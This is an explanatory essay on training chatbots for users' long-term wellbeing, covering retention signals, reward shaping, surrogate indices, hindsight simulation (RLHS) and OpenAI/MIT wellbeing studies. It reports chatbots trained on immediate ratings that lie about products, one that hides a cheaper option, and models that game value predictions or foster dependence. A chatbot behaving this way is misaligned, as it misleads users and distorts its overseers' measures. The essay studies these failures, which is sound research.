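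Kirk and colleagues also found that, among individual participants, liking and wanting both rose for 45%, while 23% wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less. The team estimates that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more falls into the second group. This classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so it groups someone whose liking fell slightly with someone who had become miserable and attached.

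The trial can't show whether any of these people would have come back on their own, because the team paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks. As a check on what participants said, the team told them at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as in a separate trial of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the team had not assigned people to the two trials at random. The goodbye rate did not differ on average between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

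Because participants were paid, they kept talking to the cold versions long enough to warm to them. Ordinary retention figures wouldn't show this. In an open market, many would presumably have left in the first week, when the gap in appeal was widest, and the company would have concluded that people don't want a businesslike chatbot.

### From hearts to return visits at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta tried to train for retention indirectly. They thought it would be hard to predict from a single reply, so they looked for a quick signal that correlates with users returning later. They wanted the signal to be common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", which they check later by looking at the models trained on it.

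The team checked whether people's feedback on their first day with Meta AI predicted whether they were active between days 8 and 14. Ten percentage points more hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in that period. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. In a group where 40% of people would otherwise return, 8% higher odds means that about 42% do. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent and how many images they requested on the first day, but not for how enthusiastic they were to begin with. An enthusiastic newcomer may both leave hearts and come back, without either causing the other.

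The team next trained the heart predictor, which reads up to ten earlier turns of a conversation along with the reply. Hearts are rare, so the team raised their share of the training data to one in ten. The predictor learned to recognise warmth and encouragement, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

In the A/B test of the versions trained with this predictor, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues don't report retention, but there is reason to expect almost no effect. Even the heaviest weight on hearts raised them only from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. If the first-day figures also count hearts per reply, and if hearts caused people to return, a change that small would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. A company can choose a signal because it predicts return and increase it substantially, yet have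 no reason to expect more people to return.

The model's way of collecting hearts may even have put people off. Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on hearts. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Some people may welcome fewer questions, so the effect on retention is unclear. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a farewell when the user is leaving.

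### Telling habit from value

Return visits are the strongest evidence that a chatbot helped when the user can judge whether the last visit helped, has good alternatives, decides to return without a prompt, and has a need that recurs. A programmer choosing between coding assistants meets all four conditions. Someone who talks every night to a companion chatbot that sends the first message may have only the recurring need. A company could reasonably give return visits a lot of weight for the coding assistant and very little for the companion.

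When users may be acting out of habit, Kleinberg and colleagues propose interrupting them. Suggesting a break prompts users to decide deliberately whether to continue. If many leave as soon as they see the suggestion, impulse was probably keeping them there, but if nearly all continue, they probably still wanted something. ChatGPT's break reminders could supply this evidence, although neither of their buttons lets users report that they wish they had stopped earlier.

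A company could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they do spend. In the example above with $p=0.75$, users want two items and consume five. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this gap a target, since people who never visit have no time spent there to regret. They would use surveys mainly to interpret behavioural data, which is much more plentiful. Longer visits are probably a good sign if satisfaction rises with their length, and a warning if it falls.

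The same check would work for return visits. A company could ask a random sample of users whether, looking back over the month, they would choose to use the chatbot as much again. If the most frequent visitors were the least likely to say yes, the company would have reason to doubt that a rise in daily use meant the chatbot was helping. This resembles Anthropic's standard for acceptable reliance, except that the user answers the question instead of the model.

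Such a question can identify people who return against their own better judgment, but not those whose judgment the chatbot has distorted. A trial would depend less on users' opinions of the chatbot. Researchers could randomly choose some users to go without it for a few weeks, as in the trial where people deactivated Facebook, and compare how they were doing with how the other users were doing. They could then see how many people went back once they were free to choose.

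## How could an answer that arrives weeks later train a chatbot?

Suppose a company surveys its chatbot's million users once a month, asking whether the chatbot's help was worthwhile. If 5% respond, the company gets 50,000 answers. If each respondent had 60 conversations that month, one answer has to cover all 60, and perhaps several hundred chatbot replies. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply, but when someone reports a bad month, the company can't tell whether the cause was the career advice on the 3rd, the flattery on the 19th or something unrelated to the chatbot, such as a broken boiler. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a late result.

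Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people answer the survey on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each user asks for advice about work once in the month, and a flattering reply lowers their score by 0.02 points on average compared with an honest one. Even if the company randomly chose who got which reply, it would need about 314,000 survey answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take more than six months, and the result would cover only one kind of reply.

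The same survey works far better for comparing whole chatbots. If one version flattered people in all 60 conversations and the effects added up, its users would answer 1.2 points lower, and about 90 survey answers would be enough to detect the difference. A company can therefore learn which of two chatbots is better long before it learns which replies caused the difference.

Spotify had this problem when it tried to recommend podcasts for their effect over months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifelong health. They add that the value of one action can depend on later ones, since introducing someone to a podcast may only be useful if the app recommends it again. Similarly, honest advice about a quarrel may not help much unless the chatbot helps the user act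 on it a week later.

The simplest approach is to give every reply in the month the same score. Over enough users the errors cancel out, because boilers break as often after good advice as after bad. But that takes a lot of data, and until then training discourages good replies to people who were unlucky.

### Three training designs

Anderson and colleagues, who proposed the opt-in wellbeing mode, describe three ways to train on longer-term results, some of which need far more resources than others. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, but weeks of them can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation.

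The cheapest design scores each reply on behaviour that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. A judge model could check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of ending it too early, whether it invites them to consider another person's perspective, and whether it offers support without endorsing their interpretation. The company gets these scores immediately and needs no survey, but Anderson and colleagues say researchers would still have to check whether the scores track outcomes that matter. Even if people who readily take other perspectives are happier, a chatbot may not make anyone happier by asking how the other person sees things. A model could also learn to add that question to every reply.

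A value model costs more, because the company first has to collect some outcomes. It trains the model on past conversations whose results it knows, and the model learns to predict the result from an unfinished conversation. After two weeks of messages about the ambiguous signals, for example, it might predict 0.45 on a scale from 0 (regret) to 1 (clarity). The company can then score a reply by how much it changes the prediction. A standard way to do this is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It adds this bonus to the reward for each step:

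$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the conversation before the step, $s'$ is the conversation after it, and $\Phi$ is the value model's prediction. The number $\gamma$ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. The table uses $\gamma = 1$ and invented predictions.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reassures the user | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
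| Chatbot asks what would settle the question | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Chatbot helps the user plan a frank talk | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| User answers the survey with 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 (nothing left to predict) | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 |

Each reply now has its own reward, weeks before the survey. The rewards add up to 0.30, the survey answer (0.80) minus the prediction before the first reply (0.50), because the predictions in between cancel out. The chatbot couldn't affect the starting prediction, so the behaviour that leads to the best survey answers still gets the most reward, even if the value model's later predictions were wrong. A poor value model can slow training, however.

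But the cancellation depends on the last row. For the 95% of users who never answer, the rewards would add up to 0.20, the last prediction minus the first. The chatbot could get more reward by raising the value model's later predictions, even if the conversations weren't successful. In effect, the company would again be training on a reward model, but one that had learned from later outcomes instead of immediate ratings.

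Shaping also doesn't help choose the goal. If the company replaced the survey answer with whether the user was still active after 30 days, the same arithmetic would train a companion chatbot to keep people coming back, and the chatbot would learn to do so faster. Anderson and colleagues say that the technique helps with credit assignment, but that someone still has to specify the long-term objective.

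Their most expensive design compares whole trajectories, meaning all the exchanges between a user and the chatbot over a period. The company would train the model to prefer trajectories that end in clarity or low regret over those that end with the user saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The company wouldn't have to decide which reply was responsible, but it would have to collect an outcome for every trajectory.

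Those outcomes also come from people with different lives. With the survey numbers above, if two users' chatbots differed only in their advice about work, the user who got the honest answer would report the better month just 50.3% of the time. If all 60 conversations differed, that would rise to 66%. The comparison is therefore much more informative when the two chatbots behaved differently throughout the month.

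Both the value model and the trajectory comparison require a company to keep weeks of personal conversations and link them to survey answers. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and a risk to privacy. They would make them opt-in and collect as little data as possible, which would leave fewer labels to train on.

### Early signs of a late result

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so a cancer trial may measure tumour size instead of survival. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast.

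Their method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment, where researchers know who received a programme and how everyone was doing soon afterwards, but not how things turned out. The other records both the early measurements and the final outcome for a different group of people, and it needn't include who received the programme. Researchers use the second set to learn how the early measurements predict the outcome, then apply that forecast to the people in the experiment. In the simplest case,

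$$\text{estimated long-term effect} = \sum_j (\text{effect on surrogate } j) \times (\text{weight of surrogate } j)$$

A chatbot company could try this with a version that challenges users more. In a made-up example, people who asked the new version for advice feel 0.2 points clearer about their decision a week later than people who asked the old one, and are 0.1 points further along in acting on it. In the company's older data, each extra point of clarity went with 0.5 points more satisfaction after six months, and each extra point of progress with 0.8. The estimated effect on satisfaction after six months is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 points.

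The estimate is correct only under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means the groups in the experiment were comparable, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* means the programme affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. *Comparability* means the early measurements predict the outcome equally well in both datasets.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Athey and colleagues give the example of small school classes, which may raise children's later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. In the chatbot test, a user who is assured that a quarrel wasn't their fault may feel clear and act at once. They would score well on both early measurements but might still lose a friend. A company with only these two datasets couldn't detect the error, because it never sees the treatment and the final outcome for the same person.

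*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that surrogacy can also fail if something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, people with supportive families may feel clearer about their decisions and also be more satisfied six months later. Randomly assigning people to chatbots doesn't solve this, because the company still hasn't randomized who feels clear.

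Surrogates can still work well. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside, and for the other three places they hid who had received the training. They still came close to Riverside's true nine-year effects using employment, earnings and welfare records from only the first six quarters. Their estimate for average employment was also more precise than one based on the full nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

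Athey and colleagues allow that some programmes may need more than 18 months of data, and they propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) argues that researchers should evaluate a surrogate before it replaces the real outcome, and develops ways to do so across many trials. For a chatbot company, this would mean running several A/B tests for the full six months and checking each time whether the version that did better on the one-week measurements also did better at six months.

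Training a chatbot on a surrogate is more likely to make the surrogate unreliable than using it in an experiment, as happened with Meta's heart predictor. A chatbot trained to make people feel clear might learn ways of producing clarity that were rare in the older data. Comparability would then fail, because clarity would no longer predict the later outcome as it did in that data.

### What Spotify does while it waits

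Spotify's recommender system shows one way to make a distant outcome manageable. Maystre and colleagues noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. They scored each recommendation as

$$\text{score} = P(\text{user tries the podcast}) \times \text{expected days of listening in the next 60}$$

Suppose 10% of people try a podcast, and those who try it play it on 2 days. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score of 0.2. A podcast that only 6% try but play on 8 days scores 0.48, so it ranks higher. In one A/B test, recommendations made this way led to 81% more listening over 60 days among the users they affected.

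The method counts only later listening to the recommended podcast and ignores everything else the person does in the app, which removes most of the noise. In illustrative experiments on past data, it needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general-purpose approach. The method assumes that recommendations benefit people in the long term mainly by helping them form habits with particular podcasts. If a new favourite podcast kept someone up at night or displaced something they valued more, the score would not reflect it.

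A chatbot company could similarly narrow its survey from the whole month to one piece of advice. It could ask, "Three weeks ago you wanted help with a disagreement with your sister. Was the advice worthwhile?" The answer would cover one or a few conversations instead of 60, and the user's boiler would affect it less. But it would miss any gradual effects of using the chatbot, such as relying on it for ordinary decisions.

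Spotify counted 60 days of listening, so it couldn't judge a new podcast for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses each day's results as they come in. The system learns from older podcasts how listening on early days relates to listening later. It starts with a typical forecast for a new podcast, revises it each day as listeners return or stay away, and tracks how uncertain the forecast still is.

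The team simulated this with real listening records from 200 podcasts. Judging podcasts by whether people returned the next day worked poorly. Waiting for the full result worked about as poorly for the first 60 days, then improved as results arrived. The system that revised its forecasts daily did almost as well as an imaginary one that knew every result immediately. But without what it had learned from older podcasts, the system did no better than waiting for the full result.

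Spotify then compared daily revision with the method that waits 60 days, in a two-month A/B test in an app with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released podcasts, each recommendation shown under daily revision led to over 50% more days of listening. Across all podcasts the gain was 7%, although slightly fewer people tried what the app recommended. Spotify now uses daily revision for podcast recommendations worldwide.

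Zhang and colleagues treat early listening as an imperfect sign of the final result and correct the forecast when that result arrives, so they don't need surrogacy. But the system must have learned the right relationship between early and late listening from older podcasts. They don't guarantee when that will be true, although the method worked on their data.

A chatbot might similarly ask the next day whether the user had sent the difficult message, a week later about the reply, and after two months whether sending it had been a good idea. Each answer would improve the forecast. But most people ignore surveys, whereas Spotify records every user's listening automatically. Each chatbot reply is also usually for one person, while thousands of people hear the same podcast, so a company would have to group similar pieces of advice. Grouping can hide large differences. An earlier version of the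 Spotify work, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), found that podcasts differed widely in how well they kept listeners, even within one category.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the wait in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A model simulates what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

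The method is based on a particular explanation of why immediate ratings fail. When a user rates advice on the spot, they have to predict how it will turn out, and their prediction depends partly on what the chatbot has just told them. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. Liang and colleagues express this with two ways of calculating the value of a conversation, simplified here:

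$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In both formulas, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ stands for the facts, such as whether a television has the resolution the user needs. $U(s,z)$ is how well things go for the user, given the facts and what the user decides to do. The foresight value averages $U$ over the user's beliefs about the facts, $b(\cdot \mid z)$, which the chatbot can influence, while the hindsight value averages it over $P_W$, the predictions of a world model, a separate simulation of what is true and what will happen.

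In a hypothetical example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure that it does and buys it.

| Reply | Customer's action | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate world model | Hindsight value, world model puts 30% on 8K |
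|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of 8K | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| "None has 8K" | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on hindsight discourages the lie that training on foresight rewards. The last column shows why the world model doesn't have to be perfect. The model wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of being suitable, but that chance stays the same whatever the chatbot tells the customer, so exaggeration raises the customer's hopes without improving the simulated result.

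A less accurate world model could still reward lying. If it put the chance of 8K at 70%, buying would have a hindsight value of 0.40, and the chatbot would gain by persuading the customer to buy, honestly or not. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for creating false hopes, but not the reward for steering people towards choices that the world model wrongly favours.

The world model must also make its predictions without seeing the chatbot's replies, or the chatbot could influence it as well. This is easy in a shop, where a table lists the facts about each product. It is harder when someone asks about their marriage, because most of the information available to the model comes from the conversation. A developer could give the model only the user's messages, but by the tenth message the user may be repeating what the chatbot said.

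Liang and colleagues also prove that raters judge more accurately when they see further ahead. Suppose each later period counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, and the benefit in any period lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If raters see only the first $N$ periods after the conversation, the measured difference between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

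With $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between −1 and 1, the largest possible difference between two chatbots is 20. After 10 periods the error could still be as large as 6.3, but after 50 it is below 0.1. The proof assumes that raters choose in a roughly rational way once they see what happened. The proof shows that waiting long enough helps, but developers would still have to find out how long to wait after a decision to change careers.

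### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. A table lists each product's price and eight features, some of which are marked as unspecified. Only the chatbot can see the table, so the customer has to ask it about the products.

The score for true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks the required feature. If the product has it, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

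A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings instead of people. The team used 10,000 of its comparisons to train two much smaller chatbots, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For the ordinary version, the simulated customer compared two conversations straight away, while for the hindsight version it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

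Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that made false claims, in one case telling a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Llama 2 version's average rating reached 0.97 while its true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised true utility to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when Llama 2 itself served as the world model in place of the much larger model.

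True utility fell to −0.71 with reinforcement learning using a reward model, but only to −0.51 when the chatbot learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons, perhaps because it had fewer chances to find misleading replies that scored well. Hindsight brought true utility to 0.18 with both methods.

The same pattern appeared when the simulated customers chose restaurants and online courses. Some effects of the shopping training also carried over to unrelated tasks. On tests for invented facts, Llama 3 scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On a test of sycophancy, which measures how much the model's answers shift to match the user's stated preferences, the corresponding scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, where lower is better. Training with hindsight therefore reduced sycophancy only slightly.

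### What 200 shoppers reported

The team next recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half dealt with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained with hindsight, both based on Llama 3. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received replies the chatbot had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the team counted a return as regret.

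| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company running an ordinary A/B test would have found no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight. Once people knew the outcome, the other chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point. Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

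This is strong evidence that raters judge advice better when they know how it turned out. It's weaker evidence about how the passage of time affects ratings, because the median participant finished in just under five minutes. It doesn't show whether people would rate their own decisions as accurately in a real survey weeks later. The participants were also shopping to meet a requirement the researchers had given them, apparently with none of their own money at stake.

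Both chatbots learned from a simulated customer, so the comparison with RLHF is less direct than the name suggests. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against real people by asking 30 participants in each of ten scenarios which of two shops they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small test, because a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 attempts. A majority vote also hides disagreement, and people probably disagree more about personal advice than about a television that lacks a required feature.

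### From televisions to personal advice

One failure in the shopping task matters even more in other settings. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 model and said it was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, found that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. Raters in this version saw only what happened with the product they chose, so training didn't penalise the chatbot for concealing a better one.

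People answering a delayed survey are in the same position. Someone who stayed in a job on a chatbot's advice finds out what staying was like, but not what would have happened if they had left. When Liang and colleagues also showed the rater all the relevant information, including about the other products, ratings again aligned with true utility. A simulation can in principle provide that information by running the same person through both choices. Surveys can't show what one person's other choice would have led to, but comparing large groups who received different advice would show which advice worked better on average.

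Personal advice is much harder to simulate. In the shop, the world model only has to look up whether a product has a feature. To judge advice about an estranged parent, it would have to predict how the user words the message, how the parent responds and how both feel a year later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture decisions with many stages, and that people value the same outcome differently. They also tested only small chatbots, which may be easier to correct than larger ones that can mislead more skilfully.

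Simulated people are another weak point. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared a model playing buyers with the real buyers it was imitating. Its accuracy in predicting their responses varied widely from person to person, and giving it more examples widened the variation. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students who held a specific misconception. They tended to abandon it and solve the problem again after any feedback, even feedback that didn't address the mistake. A simulated conspiracy theorist might be just as easy to correct. Training on one would then make a gentle hint look sufficient, when a real believer might ignore it.

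Researchers are working on both halves of the problem. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) starts from a real conversation and a written description of the user. Several models play that user, a judge identifies where their behaviour differs from the real person's, and another model revises the description. Here hindsight improves the simulated person instead of the chatbot. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies hindsight to agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. A teacher model reassesses each action in light of its result, and training moves the agent towards the teacher's judgment. The consequences are real, but they arrive as soon as the agent acts and concern whether a task succeeded.

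A company could train a chatbot on simulated outcomes and check them against delayed surveys of real users. The simulator can score every reply immediately, which the surveys are too few and too late to do, but it may be wrong about people. If 20% of simulated users regretted quitting their jobs on the chatbot's advice and 40% of real respondents did, the simulator would be too optimistic about quitting. With 50,000 answers a month, the company could detect an error that large even if only a few hundred respondents had asked about leaving a job, and correct the simulator before training on it again.

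## Can reported wellbeing detect what a chatbot does to people?

A survey about one piece of advice can't detect gradual effects, such as a user losing touch with friends. Wellbeing questionnaires might, and OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used several to study people who talked to ChatGPT for a month.

### What the questionnaires ask

Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. People rate five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Totals range from 5 to 35. The statements don't mention health, work or marriage, so each person decides how much those count.

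The PERMA Profiler has 23 questions, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Each component's score is the average of the answers to three questions. The other eight questions cover negative emotion, health, loneliness and overall happiness. Separate scores can show changes that an overall average would not show. If a user's relationships score fell from 7 to 5 while accomplishment rose from 5 to 7, the average would stay the same.

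The OpenAI and MIT research used neither questionnaire as a main measure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes four others, each scored as an average of its answers.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (8 questions) | Feeling isolated | 1–4 | More lonely |
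| Lubben Social Network Scale (6 questions) | Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | More contact |
| Affective Dependence Scale (9 questions) | Intense longing, loss of autonomy, negative feelings | 1–5 | More dependent |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, use to change one's mood | 1–5 | More signs of addiction |

### Mood, satisfaction and functioning

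Mood is how someone feels at the moment, life satisfaction is how they judge their life as a whole, and functioning is how well they manage things like work, sleep and relationships. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing mainly by long-term functioning. They point out that a woman in labour may be in great pain but extremely happy, and that an athlete may be proud of a workout that hurt.

Good advice can move the three in opposite directions. Suppose a man complains to a chatbot that his adult daughter rarely talks to him. The chatbot points out that, by his own account, he criticises her whenever she calls. The numbers below are invented.

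| When | Mood (0–10) | Life satisfaction (5–35) | Calls with his daughter in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| That evening | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| One month later | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Six months later | 7 | 26 | 4 |

After a month, he and his daughter talk more often, but he is less satisfied with his life because he now thinks he was a poor father for years. A developer who looked only at life satisfaction after one month would conclude that the advice had done harm. The number of calls better reflects the advice's effect here, but it would be the same if he were phoning out of guilt and dreading every conversation. Bad advice could also lower his satisfaction after a month, so the developer would need several measures and a later survey to tell whether the advice was mistaken or had helped him see a painful truth.

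### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT after demonstrating a more humanlike voice for it in May 2024. Some outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when they finished trying the voice, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI worked with MIT on a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in detail.

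The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and received $100. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text only, a voice with a professional and emotionally distant manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality than usual. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people received personal prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", some received practical prompts about subjects such as budgeting, and others could talk about anything. The nine combinations had an average of 109 people each.

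At the end of the month, participants were on average less lonely than at the start, but they also socialised less. A company that measured only one of these would have reported an improvement or a decline depending on which it chose. Perhaps the chatbot comforted people while taking time they would have spent with others. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, so both changes might have happened anyway.

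The first version of the results, from March 2025, suggested that voice was better than text. Among people who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with a voice version reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use. But people chose how long to talk, and the version they received may have influenced that choice. Comparing only people with equal usage can therefore undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if an engaging voice drew lonely people into long conversations, people who used voice a lot would be lonelier than people who used text a lot, even if voice had made no one lonelier.

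Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in the later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They detected no significant effects of the assigned chatbot versions or conversation types on any of the four outcomes.

The versions may still have differed in how good they were for people. With about 327 people using each one, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD in final scores, or a somewhat smaller difference after adjusting for starting scores. Changes to social media rankings usually move wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, and the trial would probably have missed an effect that small. The team first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so changes in those scores leave out any effect of the first seven days. About 61% of recruits didn't finish, so the remaining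 groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

### What ordinary users reported

OpenAI also studied people who were using ChatGPT as they chose. In November 2024, it showed an optional 11-question survey to two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's humanlike voice feature. One group was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users.

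The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey questions were mostly about people's relationship with ChatGPT rather than their lives in general, so the answers can't show whether the power users were worse off. The survey also appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

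OpenAI compared these answers with people's conversations. It used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The study included about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, and for most of them any given sign appeared rarely or never. In the top tenth of users the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' behaviour stayed about the same, while small groups became either more emotional or less emotional. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives had caused those changes.

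### Why the heaviest users fared worst

In the trial, most people stayed close to the required total of 140 minutes, but a few used ChatGPT far longer. The people who used it most reported the largest fall in social contact and the largest increases in dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so differences in use accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

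The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the link between use and declining social contact doesn't by itself show that heavy use harms people. People who started with less social contact did use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but that doesn't explain the link. They tended to gain a little contact by the end, probably because extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average. Adjusting for where people started, using the correlations that Phang and colleagues report, makes the link very slightly stronger, at about −0.22. Fang and colleagues also found that longer use predicted less social contact at the end, after adjusting for the starting level.

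Events during the month are a more serious problem. Someone whose partner left in week two might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night. Their starting scores wouldn't reflect the breakup, and the chatbot might even have made a bad month easier. The questionnaire on problematic use adds another difficulty because it covers preoccupation with ChatGPT and loss of control over using it. Heavy users would be likely to score higher whether or not the chatbot had harmed them.

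The same research shows the risk of inferring causes from what people choose. Among ordinary users, most signs of emotion appeared between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice conversations contained more of these signs. Apparently, people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice. Similarly, people who are having a hard time may choose long conversations.

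Researchers could test how heavy chatbot use affects people by randomly varying how much they use one, for example by limiting some to ten minutes a day and letting others talk for an hour. If the second group lost more contact with friends, the extra use would probably be the cause. Until someone does this, heavy use is a reason to ask how a person is doing, but it isn't evidence of how the chatbot affected them.

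### How many people a comparison needs

A developer could compare the average wellbeing of two versions' users at the end of a month-long A/B test. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to detect. If $d$ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, then the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

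The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $d$. Because $d$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Difference (SD) | Answers needed per version | People to ask per version if 5% respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 7,800 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 780,000 |
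| 0.01 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |

Scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale go up to 35 and typically have a standard deviation of around 6 points, so a difference of 0.05 SD is 0.3 points. The average would rise by that much if three people in ten raised one of their five answers by one step.

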